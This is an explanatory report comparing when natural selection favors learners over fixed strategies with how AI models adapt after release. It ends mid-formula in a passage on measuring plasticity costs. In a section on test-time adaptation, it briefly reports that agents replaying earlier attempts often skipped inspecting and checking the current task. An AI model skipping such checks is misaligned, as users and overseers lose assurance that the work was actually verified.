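# The evolution of plasticity: when selection favors learners over fixed strategies, in organisms and in AI models

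## Plasticity, learning and selection, in organisms and in AI models

Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits or behavior in different conditions. *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, by Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto, uses three animals to illustrate the range of solutions that natural selection can arrive at. Zebra stripes are a fixed trait, present wherever the animal grows up. Some species of *Daphnia*, the water flea, respond to a cue, growing defensive armor only when they detect signs of predators. Sticklebacks, which are small fish, learn from their own experience by trying different ways of handling food and keeping the ones that work.

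Biologists have long asked when selection favors animals that learn over animals whose behavior is innate. Learning can fit behavior to conditions that an animal's ancestors never met, but it takes time, and some mistakes are fatal. The question now also applies to AI. Developers used to leave AI models unchanged after release, but many AI systems now retain some information from one use to the next, and developers have begun to retrain a few of them continually on data from their use.

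### The biological terms

A genotype is the set of genes an organism inherits. A phenotype is the set of traits that those genes and the organism's surroundings jointly produce, including size, color, diet and habits. Natural selection occurs when some inherited variants leave more descendants than others and so become more common.

A hypothetical leaf-eating beetle lives for one summer in a valley of willows and birches. In some years the willow leaves are nourishing and the birch leaves toxic, and in others the reverse is true. Beetles of one genotype hatch with a lasting preference for willow. This is a fixed strategy, a behavior set by inheritance that experience does not change. Beetles of another genotype hatch with no preference, try both trees, and keep eating from whichever agreed with them. They are learners, meaning organisms or systems that change their behavior in response to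 experience.

Biologists often measure fitness by counting survivors or offspring, or even just the food an animal collects. Frankenhuis and colleagues point out that fitness properly belongs to a genotype or strategy rather than to an individual, and that the usual measure is the lineage's long-term growth rate. These measures can rank the two beetles differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the willow-lover leaves four surviving offspring in a willow year and an average of a quarter of one in a birch year. The learner spends part of every summer sampling and leaves two each year. If the two kinds of year are equally common, the willow-lover has the higher average, 2.125 against 2. But growth compounds from year to year. After five willow years and five birch years, one willow-lover has 4⁵ × (¼)⁵ = 1 descendant, and one learner has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, if nothing else limits their numbers.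 If every year had been a willow year, the willow-lover would have left far more descendants than the learner.

A genotype's reaction norm is the set of phenotypes (traits or behaviors) it expresses in different environments, as defined in *Phenotypic plasticity made simple but not too simple* (2022). The willow-lover's reaction norm is flat because it eats willow every year, while the learner's has a slope because it eats willow in willow years and birch in birch years. Selection can act on the slope as well as on the preference, because plasticity is heritable and differs between individuals (see the review *The evolution of personality disorders*).

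A reaction norm does not specify the mechanism that produces it. A third beetle might inherit the instruction "eat birch if the spring was wet", and if wet springs reliably make birch safe, its diet would match the learner's every year. Frankenhuis and colleagues distinguish such cue-driven switches from learning because selection has already set the right response to each condition, and the animal only has to detect which condition it is in. If an alder takes root in the valley, the learner can find out whether it is edible, but the cue-follower has no instruction about it.

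Plastic responses also differ in whether the organism can undo them. *Reflections on the Role of Differentiation Processes in Forming Behavioral Phenotypes* gives the usual division between irreversible or developmental plasticity, in which conditions during growth fix a trait for life, and reversible plasticity, also called acclimation or contextual plasticity, in which an individual can adjust repeatedly. The review *Plasticity in climate change responses* includes penguin huddling among its examples of reversible plasticity. Frankenhuis and colleagues expect one-way switches where an organism spends its whole life in one of a few possible conditions, and two-way switches where conditions are likely to change during its life.

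Learning fits best with the reversible kinds of plasticity. If the willow turns toxic in July, the learning beetle can change its diet that month. But some learning is very hard to undo (the textbook case is a gosling that has imprinted on a person), and *Plasticity as a developing trait* treats plasticity as a continuum from durable changes to brief ones.

### How an AI model can adapt after release

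A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer then tests the model and releases it. The tested version, including its weights and settings, is called the release snapshot.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call a system frozen if its behavior does not adapt from one exchange to the next. A frozen system still has a very broad reaction norm, since it answers a question about tax differently from a question about beetles. But the probabilities of its possible answers depend only on the current question, so they are the same for the thousandth user who asks it as for the first. It corresponds to the cue-follower in the valley example.

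*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's behavior as π_θ(· | *c*), a policy that depends on the weights θ and the context *c*, the text the model has in front of it. Experience can therefore change later behavior only by changing θ or *c*. In practice, adaptation takes three forms, one that changes θ and two that fill *c* in quite different ways.

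In-context learning takes place within one session. Each new reply depends on the whole context, which holds the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents. A user who corrects a chatbot's spelling of a name at the start will usually see the right spelling from then on, but the correction is lost when the session closes. Pacchiardi and colleagues count this as learning because the same question can get a different answer at turn fifty than at turn one. One could object that fixed weights have only processed a longer input. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which only updates to stored state or to weights qualify. The dispute is mostly about words, but the beetle is a reason to prefer the broader definition, since its genes do not change when it learns either.

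Persistent memory carries experience from one session to the next in a store outside the model, such as notes, past conversations or written procedures. The system copies relevant parts of the store into the context when a new task arrives. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering) retrieves a stored skill, carries it out, and rewrites it based on the result, without changing the model's weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory of verdicts and corrections succeeded 2.6 times as often as the same kind of agent with a static document collection, and solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

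Weight updating changes θ itself, by training the model further on data from after its release. What the model learns this way takes up no room in the context and does not have to be retrieved. But the training takes a lot of compute, and an update that helps with one task can harm performance on others.

Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared the two channels, context and weights. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: bugs in one code repository, file handling through app interfaces, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries on one database. The agent attempted each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. Without adaptation it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%.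 Replayed attempts carry over between tasks, so in this report's terms they are a simple persistent memory that acts through the context. With replay, agents saved effort by looking things up less, but they also often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. The weight updates partly restored inspection and checking.

Nearly all the gain in this test came without changing the weights. The test covers one small model and runs of 21 to 44 tasks, so it leaves open what happens after thousands. The kind of change may matter too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods across new subjects, outdated facts and accumulating tasks. Online reinforcement learning coped best with facts that had changed, although it was sensitive to noisy reward signals.

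### What is in use at the end of 2026

Every major chatbot can learn in context, and so can the agents that companies build on them. Persistent memory has become a standard feature of consumer products within about two years. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how it developed in ChatGPT. The first version, in April 2024, mostly saved what users explicitly asked it to remember. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past conversations, and in June 2026 it began to roll out a larger system built on that process, designed for hundreds of millions of users and for time spans of several years. OpenAI later extended the system to more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, which also gives OpenAI's count of about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, including those with memory switched off. Google added memory across chats to Gemini for paying subscribers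 in February 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page*. OKdiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all keep information from conversations, though Gemini's version still has regional limits.

Updating a model's weights after release is mostly limited to research. In October 2026 Google Research described a "sleep" phase in which a model stops taking input and moves what it learned during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes this as a published method that may or may not reach a product. In a preprint from November, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, and the best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, The Rio Times' *Preprint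 Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that the model withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions, that every session started again from the original weights, and that nobody had replicated the result.

There are commercial exceptions. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its Composer model on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of real use, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if it passes. In the company's own comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. On a smaller scale, the startup Trajectory retrains customers' open models from feedback in use, and Inc. Russia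 names the legal AI company Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among its clients. Because Cursor still makes and tests each new version of Composer, the case falls between a model that learns and a developer that releases very often.

### Where the comparison is strong and where it is weak

Robotics researchers have already applied ideas about plasticity to machines. *Phenotypic Plasticity Provides a Bioinspiration Framework for Minimal Field Swarm Robotics* compares a robot's deployment to an animal's early life, when experience has lasting effects. For AI models, the rough correspondences are as follows.

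| In organisms | In AI systems | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited behavior | Behavior set by the trained weights | Good while the weights stay fixed |
| Learning | In-context learning, persistent memory, weight updating | Good, except that weight updating also changes what copies receive |
| Generation | Model version | Loose: developers design each version, and may release one in hours |
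| Lifetime | One session, or one version's deployment | Weak |
| Offspring | Running copies, fine-tuned variants or the next version | Weak |
| Fitness | Adoption by users, or continued development | Weak: people choose, for their own reasons |

A beetle's lifetime has a clear start and end, and what it learned about willow is lost when it dies. A chatbot's session is similar if the model learns only in context. With persistent memory, a session is no longer a good equivalent of a lifetime, because the next session starts with what the last one saved. The deployment of one version seems a better choice, but a user's stored memories can outlast the version that was running when the system saved them. The choice of lifetime affects any prediction that depends on relative timescale, the number of generations per cycle of environmental change. If a software library changes its interface once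 a month, a model that the developer replaces yearly meets about a dozen changes in its lifetime. Composer, at one version every five hours, could go through about 140 versions between changes.

It is even harder to say what counts as an AI model's offspring. A provider may run thousands of copies of a model at once, but selection cannot act on differences among them because they are identical. Fine-tuned variants, which other people make by training a released model a little further, differ from one another and inherit most of their weights. The developer's next version is the most natural successor commercially, but it may share little with its predecessor beyond training methods and data. This is one reason researchers dispute whether AI models evolve in the biological sense.

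The weights have no single counterpart in an organism. They resemble genes because every copy of the model starts with them, and they resemble the connections in a brain because training after release changes them in response to experience. In an animal, what is learned is stored separately from what is inherited, so what the beetle learns about birch changes its nervous system but not its genes. But when a developer updates a model's weights and then copies them, the copies inherit what the model learned.

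We can still use the biology, but we have to define "lifetime" and "heir" for each result. The first question is when a learner does better than a fixed strategy, given the drawbacks of learning and how fast conditions change. The second is how useful a test before release remains if selection favors learners among AI systems. An inspector who examined the learning beetle on the day it hatched would find no preference for either tree, and would know very little about its diet in August. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers track how a system changes as it learns, as well as examining the release snapshot.

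## When a learner outcompetes a fixed strategy

Learning doesn't help when the environment never changes or when it changes at random. If willow is always nourishing and birch always toxic, a beetle born preferring willow eats well from its first meal, while one that tries both trees poisons itself for nothing. If the trees swap at random between meals, trying both doesn't help either, because the last meal carries no information about the next. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) calls this the "absolute fixity argument" and describes it as the usual starting point of the theory. The argument assumes that learning itself carries some fitness penalty. Without one, a learner in either environment would do as well as its rivals, and selection would not remove it.

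So learning must be favored somewhere between these extremes, but "a variable environment" describes that range too loosely. In 1991 the behavioral ecologist David Stephens distinguished change between generations, which helps learners by making inherited preferences outdated, from change within a lifetime, which hurts them by making experience outdated. Bergman and Feldman report that he concluded learning has the advantage where conditions differ from one generation to the next but stay regular within each. The valley fits if the toxic tree differs from summer to summer but not from week to week. Most theorists now accept that both predictability and timescale matter, although Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, warn that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models.

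### How long a learner needs to catch up

A small calculation with invented numbers shows where the two kinds of change enter. Suppose a beetle chooses between trees T times, and each choice is either right or wrong. A beetle with a fixed preference is right with probability 0.7. A learner guesses on its first two choices, and is right half the time, but from the third choice on it is right with probability 0.9. The expected numbers of right choices are

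- fixed strategy: 0.7T
- learner: 2 × 0.5 + 0.9(T − 2) = 0.9T − 0.8

The learner does better than the fixed strategy when 0.9T − 0.8 > 0.7T, which means T > 4. After its two guesses, it averages 1 right choice against the fixed strategy's 1.4. It then gains 0.2 with every choice, so it draws level on the fourth and leads from the fifth. Over ten choices, it averages 8.2 right against 7.

More generally, let the learner sample for *k* choices with success rate *s* and then reach accuracy *q*, while the fixed strategy has accuracy *p*. As long as *q* is greater than *p*, the learner wins if

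T > k(q − s) / (q − p)

Changing one number at a time moves the threshold as follows.

| Change to the example | The learner wins if T exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Learner samples for 4 choices instead of 2 | 8 |
| Learner's early guesses are right a quarter of the time | 6.5 |
| Learner reaches accuracy 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 6 |
| Learner becomes perfect | 3.3 |
| Fixed strategy is right 60% of the time | 2.7 |
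| Fixed strategy is right 80% of the time | 8 |
| Fixed strategy is right 85% of the time | 16 |
| Fixed strategy is right 90% of the time | never |

Slower sampling raises the threshold proportionally. The accuracy of the fixed strategy has a much sharper effect, because the denominator approaches zero as *p* approaches *q*. Even a quick, accurate learner can therefore lose to an inherited preference that is nearly as good.

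Stephens's two kinds of change correspond to *p* and T. Change between generations lowers *p*, because an inherited preference then suits fewer of the generations that carry it. Change within a lifetime lowers T, because T counts the choices an animal makes before it has to start learning again. Suppose the toxic tree can change every three meals, and the fixed preference still suits 70% of these periods. A learner that starts over each time averages 1.9 correct choices out of three, against 2.1 for the fixed strategy, and a longer life doesn't help the learner. In practice the learner would do worse, because it would also need time to notice each change.

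Variation across space can have the same effect as change over time. Young beetles that settle far from where their parents lived meet new conditions even if no single place ever changes. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) therefore includes both kinds of variation in its comparison of foragers that learn a habitat's quality from earlier food patches with foragers that leave each patch by a genetically fixed rule.

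The calculation includes the learner's early mistakes but no other disadvantage of being able to learn. A disadvantage equal in value to one right choice would raise the threshold from 4 to 9. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, add that predictions should account for opportunity costs, meaning whatever else the animal could have gained in the meantime. The calculation also counts every mistake as one lost point, so it handles fatal mistakes poorly.

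### When a whole generation shares its luck

Average success is a reliable way to compare strategies only if each individual's luck is independent of the others'. The willow-lover (four offspring in a willow year, a quarter of one in a birch year) lost to the learner (two every year) only because the whole valley had the same kind of year. If instead half the willows were toxic every summer, and each willow-lover landed on a good or toxic one by chance, a large family of willow-lovers would have about half its members on good trees every year. The family would multiply by about 2.125 a year and slowly outgrow the learners.

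When the whole valley has good and bad years together, a bad year affects every member of the family, so none can make up for the others' losses. Because growth compounds, the right measure is the geometric mean, √(4 × ¼) = 1, which means the willow-lover's lineage neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. A single year without survivors ends the lineage, however high its arithmetic average.

This correction also lowers the break-even point. Suppose the fixed strategy's accuracy of 0.7 is an average of 0.9 in two out of three generations and 0.3 in the third, and the number of survivors is proportional to the number of right choices. Over the long run, the fixed strategy does as well as one with a constant accuracy of about 0.62, the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3. If the learner does equally well in every generation, it now outcompetes the fixed strategy when T exceeds about 2.9.

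A lineage can also protect itself against shared risk without learning, through bet-hedging, which lowers the variation of its success across conditions. In conservative bet-hedging, every member has the same middling trait. A beetle that always eats some of both leaves might leave 1.5 offspring in any year. Its average is lower than the willow-lover's 2.125, but its lineage grows while the willow-lover's does not. In diversifying bet-hedging, one genotype produces a random mix of traits. If half of a beetle's eggs hatch as willow-lovers and half as birch-lovers, then one half averages four offspring per beetle and the other a quarter of one, so the lineage multiplies by 2.125 every year.

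This mix beats the learner, although none of its beetles learn. Its 2.125 is also the most that any such mix can achieve when the two kinds of year are equally common. A learner that wasted less of the summer could achieve up to nearly four, so the outcome depends on how much the learner loses while sampling.

Bet-hedging can evolve quickly. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) describes a 2009 experiment in which Beaumont and colleagues repeatedly favored novel forms in populations of bacteria. Some populations evolved the ability to produce different forms at random.

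### Mapping the alternatives to learning

Theorists had mostly compared only two or three of these strategies at a time. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) let a wide range of them evolve in one simulation. Each animal lives for five time steps and needs to match its insulation to a temperature that rises and falls in a regular wave. Insulation stands for anything from a thick coat to huddling or sweating.

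Botero and colleagues varied the relative timescale of this cycle, R (in generations, as before), and its predictability, P. They defined P as the correlation between a cue that the animal receives and the temperature that follows, from 0 for a useless cue to 1 for a perfect one. (They also tried purely random temperatures, and found that regular or random change mattered less than whether the animals could anticipate it.)

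Each animal carries seven genetic traits. Four specify two reaction norms, each with a baseline level of insulation and a slope that sets how strongly insulation responds to the cue. A fifth sets the probability that a newborn uses one norm rather than the other. The sixth determines whether the animal responds to cues at all, and the seventh sets how often a plastic animal readjusts after development. Different trait values produce a fixed coat, a random mix of coats, a coat set once during growth, or a coat that the animal keeps adjusting.

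At the end of its life an animal's payoff is

W = exp(−0.25 × total mismatch) − 0.02 − 0.01n

where the total mismatch adds up the gaps between insulation and temperature over its life. The 0.02 is the price of developing plasticity, and *n* is the number of later adjustments. Animals that ignore cues pay neither charge. Populations of 5,000 evolved for 50,000 generations, with 100 runs for every combination of P and R. For most combinations nearly all 100 runs ended with the same kind of response, and each kind occupied its own region of the map.

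| Cues | Temperature cycle | Response that evolved | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Short | Reversible plasticity | Repeated adjustment improves the match by more than it costs |
| Good | Longer | Irreversible plasticity | Conditions change little within one life, so one adjustment is enough |
| Poor | Very short | Conservative bet-hedging | Every animal meets all conditions, so a middling coat has the smallest total mismatch |
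| Poor | Longer, so that one life covers part of a cycle | Diversifying bet-hedging | Some generations need heavy coats and others light ones, and one genotype produces both |
| Poor | Very long | Adaptive tracking | Useful mutations spread fast enough for the average coat to follow the climate, with a lag |

When cues are poorer, the border between reversible and irreversible plasticity shifts toward shorter cycles. When plasticity reduces fitness more, it is favored under a narrower range of conditions, and an animal needs better cues for responding to them to be worthwhile.

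The plastic animals in Botero and colleagues' model follow an inherited rule, like the beetle that eats birch after a wet spring. Their reversible plasticity is therefore different from learning, although Botero and colleagues do suggest cognitive ability as a possible example of it. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, point out that an inherited rule depends on how well a cue predicts what is coming, whereas a learner depends on the near future resembling its own recent past. At R = 1 a whole cycle takes five time steps, so a learner that needed two of them to find the right coat would be wrong again soon after finding it. The map is therefore best used to see which strategy a learner has to beat in each kind of environment.

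Botero and colleagues then let population size vary. An animal with a perfect match and no costs now left 2.2 offspring on average, and poorly matched populations could shrink. They moved each evolved population to a neighboring combination of P and R and followed it for another 1,000 generations. Populations usually survived even fairly large moves within their region, but moves across a border led to extinction far more often, and even a small move could cross one. In one example, reducing predictability from 0.3 to 0.2 moved animals with reversible plasticity into the bet-hedging region. Their numbers collapsed at once, and most such populations died out before the necessary mutations appeared.

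This is partly because some regions are harder to live in, especially the one with fast and unpredictable change. But extinction also rose on moves into easier regions, because evolving a new kind of response requires changes in many traits at once, and a shrinking population produces few mutations. The move from reversible to irreversible plasticity is an exception, since the population only has to stop readjusting after development.

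It is uncertain how much of this applies to real animals. Botero and colleagues list cases that agree with the regions, such as the armor of *Daphnia*, which lasts for life in one species, and birds whose migration dates have shifted slowly over many years. But they matched these cases to the map after the fact, and none tests a border between regions. They propose testing the borders on evolving microorganisms.

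### Selecting for and against learning in fruit flies

Comparing living species is a weak test of this, because nobody knows which conditions their ancestors faced. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens instead set the conditions themselves and let fruit flies evolve in them. They varied fixity, which is how consistently the same action is best across generations, and reliability, which is how consistently a fly's own experience points to the action that is best for it.

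Experimenters can select for learning in fruit flies by controlling which eggs found the next generation. Versace (2015), in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics*, explains the method with two fruit smells. A female first meets, for instance, orange with pleasant food and apple with food that tastes bad. Later she chooses between the two smells when she lays her eggs, and the experimenter founds the next generation only from eggs in the favored place. In a 2002 experiment by Mery and Kawecki, the favored place was always the one whose smell had never come with bad food, so females that remembered the pairing always had an advantage. The proportion of good learners rose significantly in about 15 generations, but not in control populations. The experiment established that learning can respond to selection, but it could not show when selection acts against learning.

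Only the eggs laid after the training period count, so sampling does not lower the fly's fitness and *k* is zero in the break-even formula. A fly that ignores her experience and always lays on orange is right as often as orange is best, and this frequency is the fixity. A fly that follows her experience is right as often as that experience is reliable. The formula therefore predicts that learning should spread where reliability exceeds fixity, and that an unlearned preference should spread where fixity is higher.

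The populations evolved for 30 generations. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a thesis, reports that the interaction of the two variables determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. As Burnham and colleagues describe the result, learning reduces reproduction in some environments, and selection acts against it there. Since the experimenters changed only the pattern of conditions, this is much stronger evidence for the absolute fixity argument than any comparison of species. However, it comes from one kind of learning, the link between a signal and a bad taste, in one species in the laboratory.

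In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) later tested whether selection acts on learning in general or on learning about particular things. They paired quinine, a bitter chemical, with colors and with odors, and varied the reliability of each pairing in every combination. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable odors learned better about odors than about colors, and flies from populations with reliable colors showed the reverse. Psychologists call this kind of bias prepared learning. After getting sick, a rat easily learns to avoid a taste but hardly ever a light, and the usual explanation is that taste was the better guide to poison as rats evolved. The fly experiment is direct evidence that such a history can produce this kind of bias.

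A fly learns from its own experience, but it inherits a tendency to learn some things more easily than others, so "learner" and "fixed strategy" are not quite opposites.

### Learning without change between generations

Most models of learning compare the learner with an animal that can perform only one inherited action. Dridi and Lehmann argue that this competitor is unrealistically weak, because animals also have innate responses to many separate things, such as fear of a predator or a liking for tasty food. Learning therefore more likely evolved in animals that already had many such responses. They find that learners can outcompete these animals too, even if every generation faces exactly the same conditions.

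Their reason is complexity, meaning the number of different situations an animal meets in its life. Suppose there are *N* situations, each with its own best response, and an animal that can store *m* responses. It can use all of this memory for innate responses, which are always right, or leave some free for learning. A learned response is worth less than an innate one but more than a guess, and the animal forgets it if the same situation doesn't come up again soon. Situations come in blocks of size *B* (such as a feeding site with its own foods, competitors and predators), and at each step a new block replaces the current one with probability *γ*.

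Now take a population whose members use all their room for innate responses, and a mutant that gives up one of these to learn. The chance that the mutant meets the same situation twice in a row is (1 − γ)/B + γ/N. The mutant spreads if

[(1 − γ)/B + γ/N] × (N − m + 1) × (learned payoff − guess payoff) > innate payoff − guess payoff

The mutant gives up a perfect response to one situation (the right side) and gains a modest improvement in every situation for which it has no innate response (the left side).

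Dridi and Lehmann's settings give an animal room for 20 responses, with payoffs of 10 for an innate response, 5.5 for a learned one and 1 for a guess. If there are 40 situations, in blocks of ten, and γ = 0.5, the left side is about 5.9 and the right side is 9, so learning fails. It succeeds from 53 situations on. Even if a learned response earns only 1.1, learning succeeds once there are about 1,800 situations. An innate response is useful only in its one situation, which turns up less often as N grows, while the animal can reuse a learning slot for whatever situation it currently faces.

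Learning still needs predictability within a lifetime. If all situations come in a single huge block, the animal almost never meets the same one twice in a row, and the condition fails for any N. In Dridi and Lehmann's numerical results, animals rely most on learning when blocks change slowly and are neither very small nor very large. When learning is efficient enough, the best animal in the model has no innate responses. No such animal seems to exist, so Dridi and Lehmann infer that something must keep real learning well short of that efficiency.

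The whole result depends on the limit *m*. If genes could store a response to every situation, innate responses would win, because Dridi and Lehmann assume that these are always right. In other respects they bias the model against learning, for example by leaving out long-term memory. The limit seems to me a reasonable assumption about genomes, but nobody has measured it. Dridi and Lehmann suggest looking for better learning in species with wide ranges, sharp senses and long lives, but they don't test this themselves.

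### Learning from others

An animal can avoid the burden of sampling by copying another animal that has already sampled. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this ability need not make a population better off.

In a version of his model with invented numbers, individual learners always find the right behavior, which is worth 1, but lose 0.2 in finding it, which leaves them with 0.8. Copiers avoid this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. In each generation, there is a 0.1 probability that conditions change and all old behavior becomes wrong.

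The first few copiers are right 90% of the time, because almost everyone they could imitate is an individual learner who had the right behavior. They earn 0.9, against 0.8 for individual learners, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose behavior may date from before the last change. If a share *x* of the population copies, a copier is right with long-run probability 0.9(1 − x)/(1 − 0.9x). This falls to 0.8 at x = 5/9, where copiers and individual learners do equally well and copying stops spreading.

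The average payoff is then 0.8, the same as before the first copier appeared. Individual learners earn 0.8 however many copiers there are, and copiers spread until their own payoff falls to 0.8. A strategy can therefore outcompete its rivals and take over more than half of a population without making that population better adapted.

This became known as Rogers's paradox, because human culture does seem to have helped people live in more places and in greater numbers. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson replied in 1995 that copying raises average fitness if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. In Rogers's model, individual learners gain nothing from the copiers around them, so average fitness does not rise.

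In 2007, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda proposed a remedy, a "critical" learner that copies first, checks the result, and learns for itself only if the copied behavior fails. In the example above, a population of critical learners always ends up with the right behavior. Copying succeeds 90% of the time, so the animals lose the 0.2 for learning only one time in ten, and the average payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The remedy requires an animal to recognize when a copied behavior has failed, and checking must lower its payoff by less than 0.18. Recognizing failure is easy when a leaf makes a beetle ill within the hour, but it may be impossible when a habit's harm shows up years later.

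Rogers's copiers also choose whom to copy at random, which real animals need not do. *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* reviews simple rules for choosing better, such as copying the most successful individual.

Copying is most useful where a mistake can kill, a risk left out of the break-even calculation. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* reports simulations in which every population began with individual learners only. In dangerous worlds where conditions could change, selection favored animals that learned both from their parents and by watching others. Animals that learned only from their parents also did well in dangerous worlds that never changed, since a parent's survival is some evidence that its habits are safe.

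## What plasticity costs and what limits it

Much of the theory assumes that the capacity for plasticity lowers fitness. The absolute fixity argument depends on such a penalty, and Botero and colleagues assumed a value of 0.02. Biologists have tried for decades to measure the penalty in real organisms, but most attempts have found little or nothing. The clearest evidence of a penalty comes from fruit flies that evolved to learn better.

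### The list of costs and limits

In 1998 Thomas DeWitt, Andrew Sih and David Sloan Wilson drew up a list of plasticity's costs and limits that biologists still use. They defined a cost as fitness that a plastic organism loses even when it produces the same trait as a fixed one, and a limit as an inability to produce the best trait. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* (De Lisle and Rowe, 2023) starts from their five costs.

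- Maintenance: the organism has to keep its sensors and regulatory machinery running. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, cites measurements of light-sensing cells in the fly's eye, where processing information takes a significant amount of energy.
- Production: making a trait in response to a cue may take more resources than making it by a fixed program. A water flea that grows a spine after detecting a predator might spend more on it than one that always grows a spine.
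- Information acquisition: finding out about current conditions takes time and energy. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently.
- Developmental instability: a genotype that responds to its surroundings may also respond to noise, and so miss the trait it would otherwise produce. *Developmental instability is genetically correlated with phenotypic plasticity, constraining heritability, and fitness* tests for this link in thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that geneticists often study.
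- Genetic costs: genes for plasticity may have harmful side effects, or sit close to harmful genes on the chromosome. In rice, some regions of the genome that affect how the weight of the seed head responds to carbon dioxide also affect the plant's total mass. If such a side effect were harmful, it would be a genetic cost.

The list also has four limits.

- Unreliable information: the cue may not match the conditions. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that snails grew defensive shells in response to sunfish that don't eat snails. The shells lowered the snails' fitness and brought no advantage.
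- Lag: the response may come too late. Fire salamander larvae grow up in temporary pools, and a larva that speeds up its development only when the pool is nearly dry may not finish in time. Sadeh, Truskanov and colleagues (2011), in *Compensatory Development and Costs of Plasticity*, varied the timing of drying cues to find out whether larvae can still change pace late in development.
- Developmental range: a plastic organism may not reach traits as extreme as a specialist's. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity* (2022) notes that the range of traits that plasticity produces within a species is often smaller than the differences between species.
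- The epiphenotype problem: a trait added late may work less well than one built in from the start. A snail that thickens a finished shell might end up with weaker armor than one that grew a thick shell from the beginning.

Biologists disagree about where costs end and limits begin, because both lower fitness. DeWitt and colleagues count developmental instability as a cost, but the thale cress paper counts it as a limit. Auld, Agrawal and Relyea (2010) define plasticity as limited if a plastic genotype's trait is further from the best value than a fixed genotype's trait. Murren, Auld and colleagues (2015) adopt this definition in *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity*. The test is clear, but it does not fully separate costs from limits. A water flea that spends energy on sensors may have less left for its spine, and this maintenance cost would then show up as a shorter spine,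 which is a limit. Murren and colleagues also suggest treating the sensory machinery as a separate trait, so that a cost of plasticity becomes the cost of one more trait.

Costs and limits both work against plasticity, so the distinction between them matters little to whether it will spread. But the usual method of measuring costs compares genotypes that express the same trait, so it leaves limits out by design.

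### How to measure a cost of plasticity

Murren and colleagues illustrate the method with three genotypes of *Daphnia*. The first always grows a short head spine, the second always grows a long one, and the third grows a long one only when it detects chemicals from predators. The offspring numbers below are invented.

| Genotype | Spine without / with predators (micrometers) | Offspring without predators | Offspring with predators |
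|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 200 / 200 | 10 | 4 |
| Always long | 800 / 800 | 8 | 8 |
| Plastic | 200 / 800 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

Without predators, the long spine lowers fitness by two offspring. This cost of the phenotype depends on the environment, because the long spine is an advantage when predators are present. The plastic flea leaves half an offspring fewer than the fixed flea with the same spine in both environments, and this difference is the cost of plasticity.

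Selection can still favor plasticity if whole generations live with or without predators and the two conditions are equally common. The plastic lineage then multiplies by √(9.5 × 7.5), or about 8.4, per generation, compared with 8 for the always-long lineage and 6.3 for the always-short lineage. The plastic genotype would lose this advantage only if plasticity reduced its number of offspring by more than about 0.94.

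Wood frogs show the same kind of advantage in nature. DiGiacopo and Hua (2020) found in *Evaluating the fitness consequences of plasticity in tolerance to pesticides* that, when pesticides were absent, populations with more plastic tolerance had lower tolerance and higher fitness than less plastic populations. The plastic frogs probably did better because they weren't maintaining a defense they didn't need.

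Researchers rarely have a perfectly matched set of genotypes like the three fleas. Instead they raise copies or close relatives of many genotypes in two environments and use regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one quantity while holding others constant. The model for one environment is

w = a + βz + Cp

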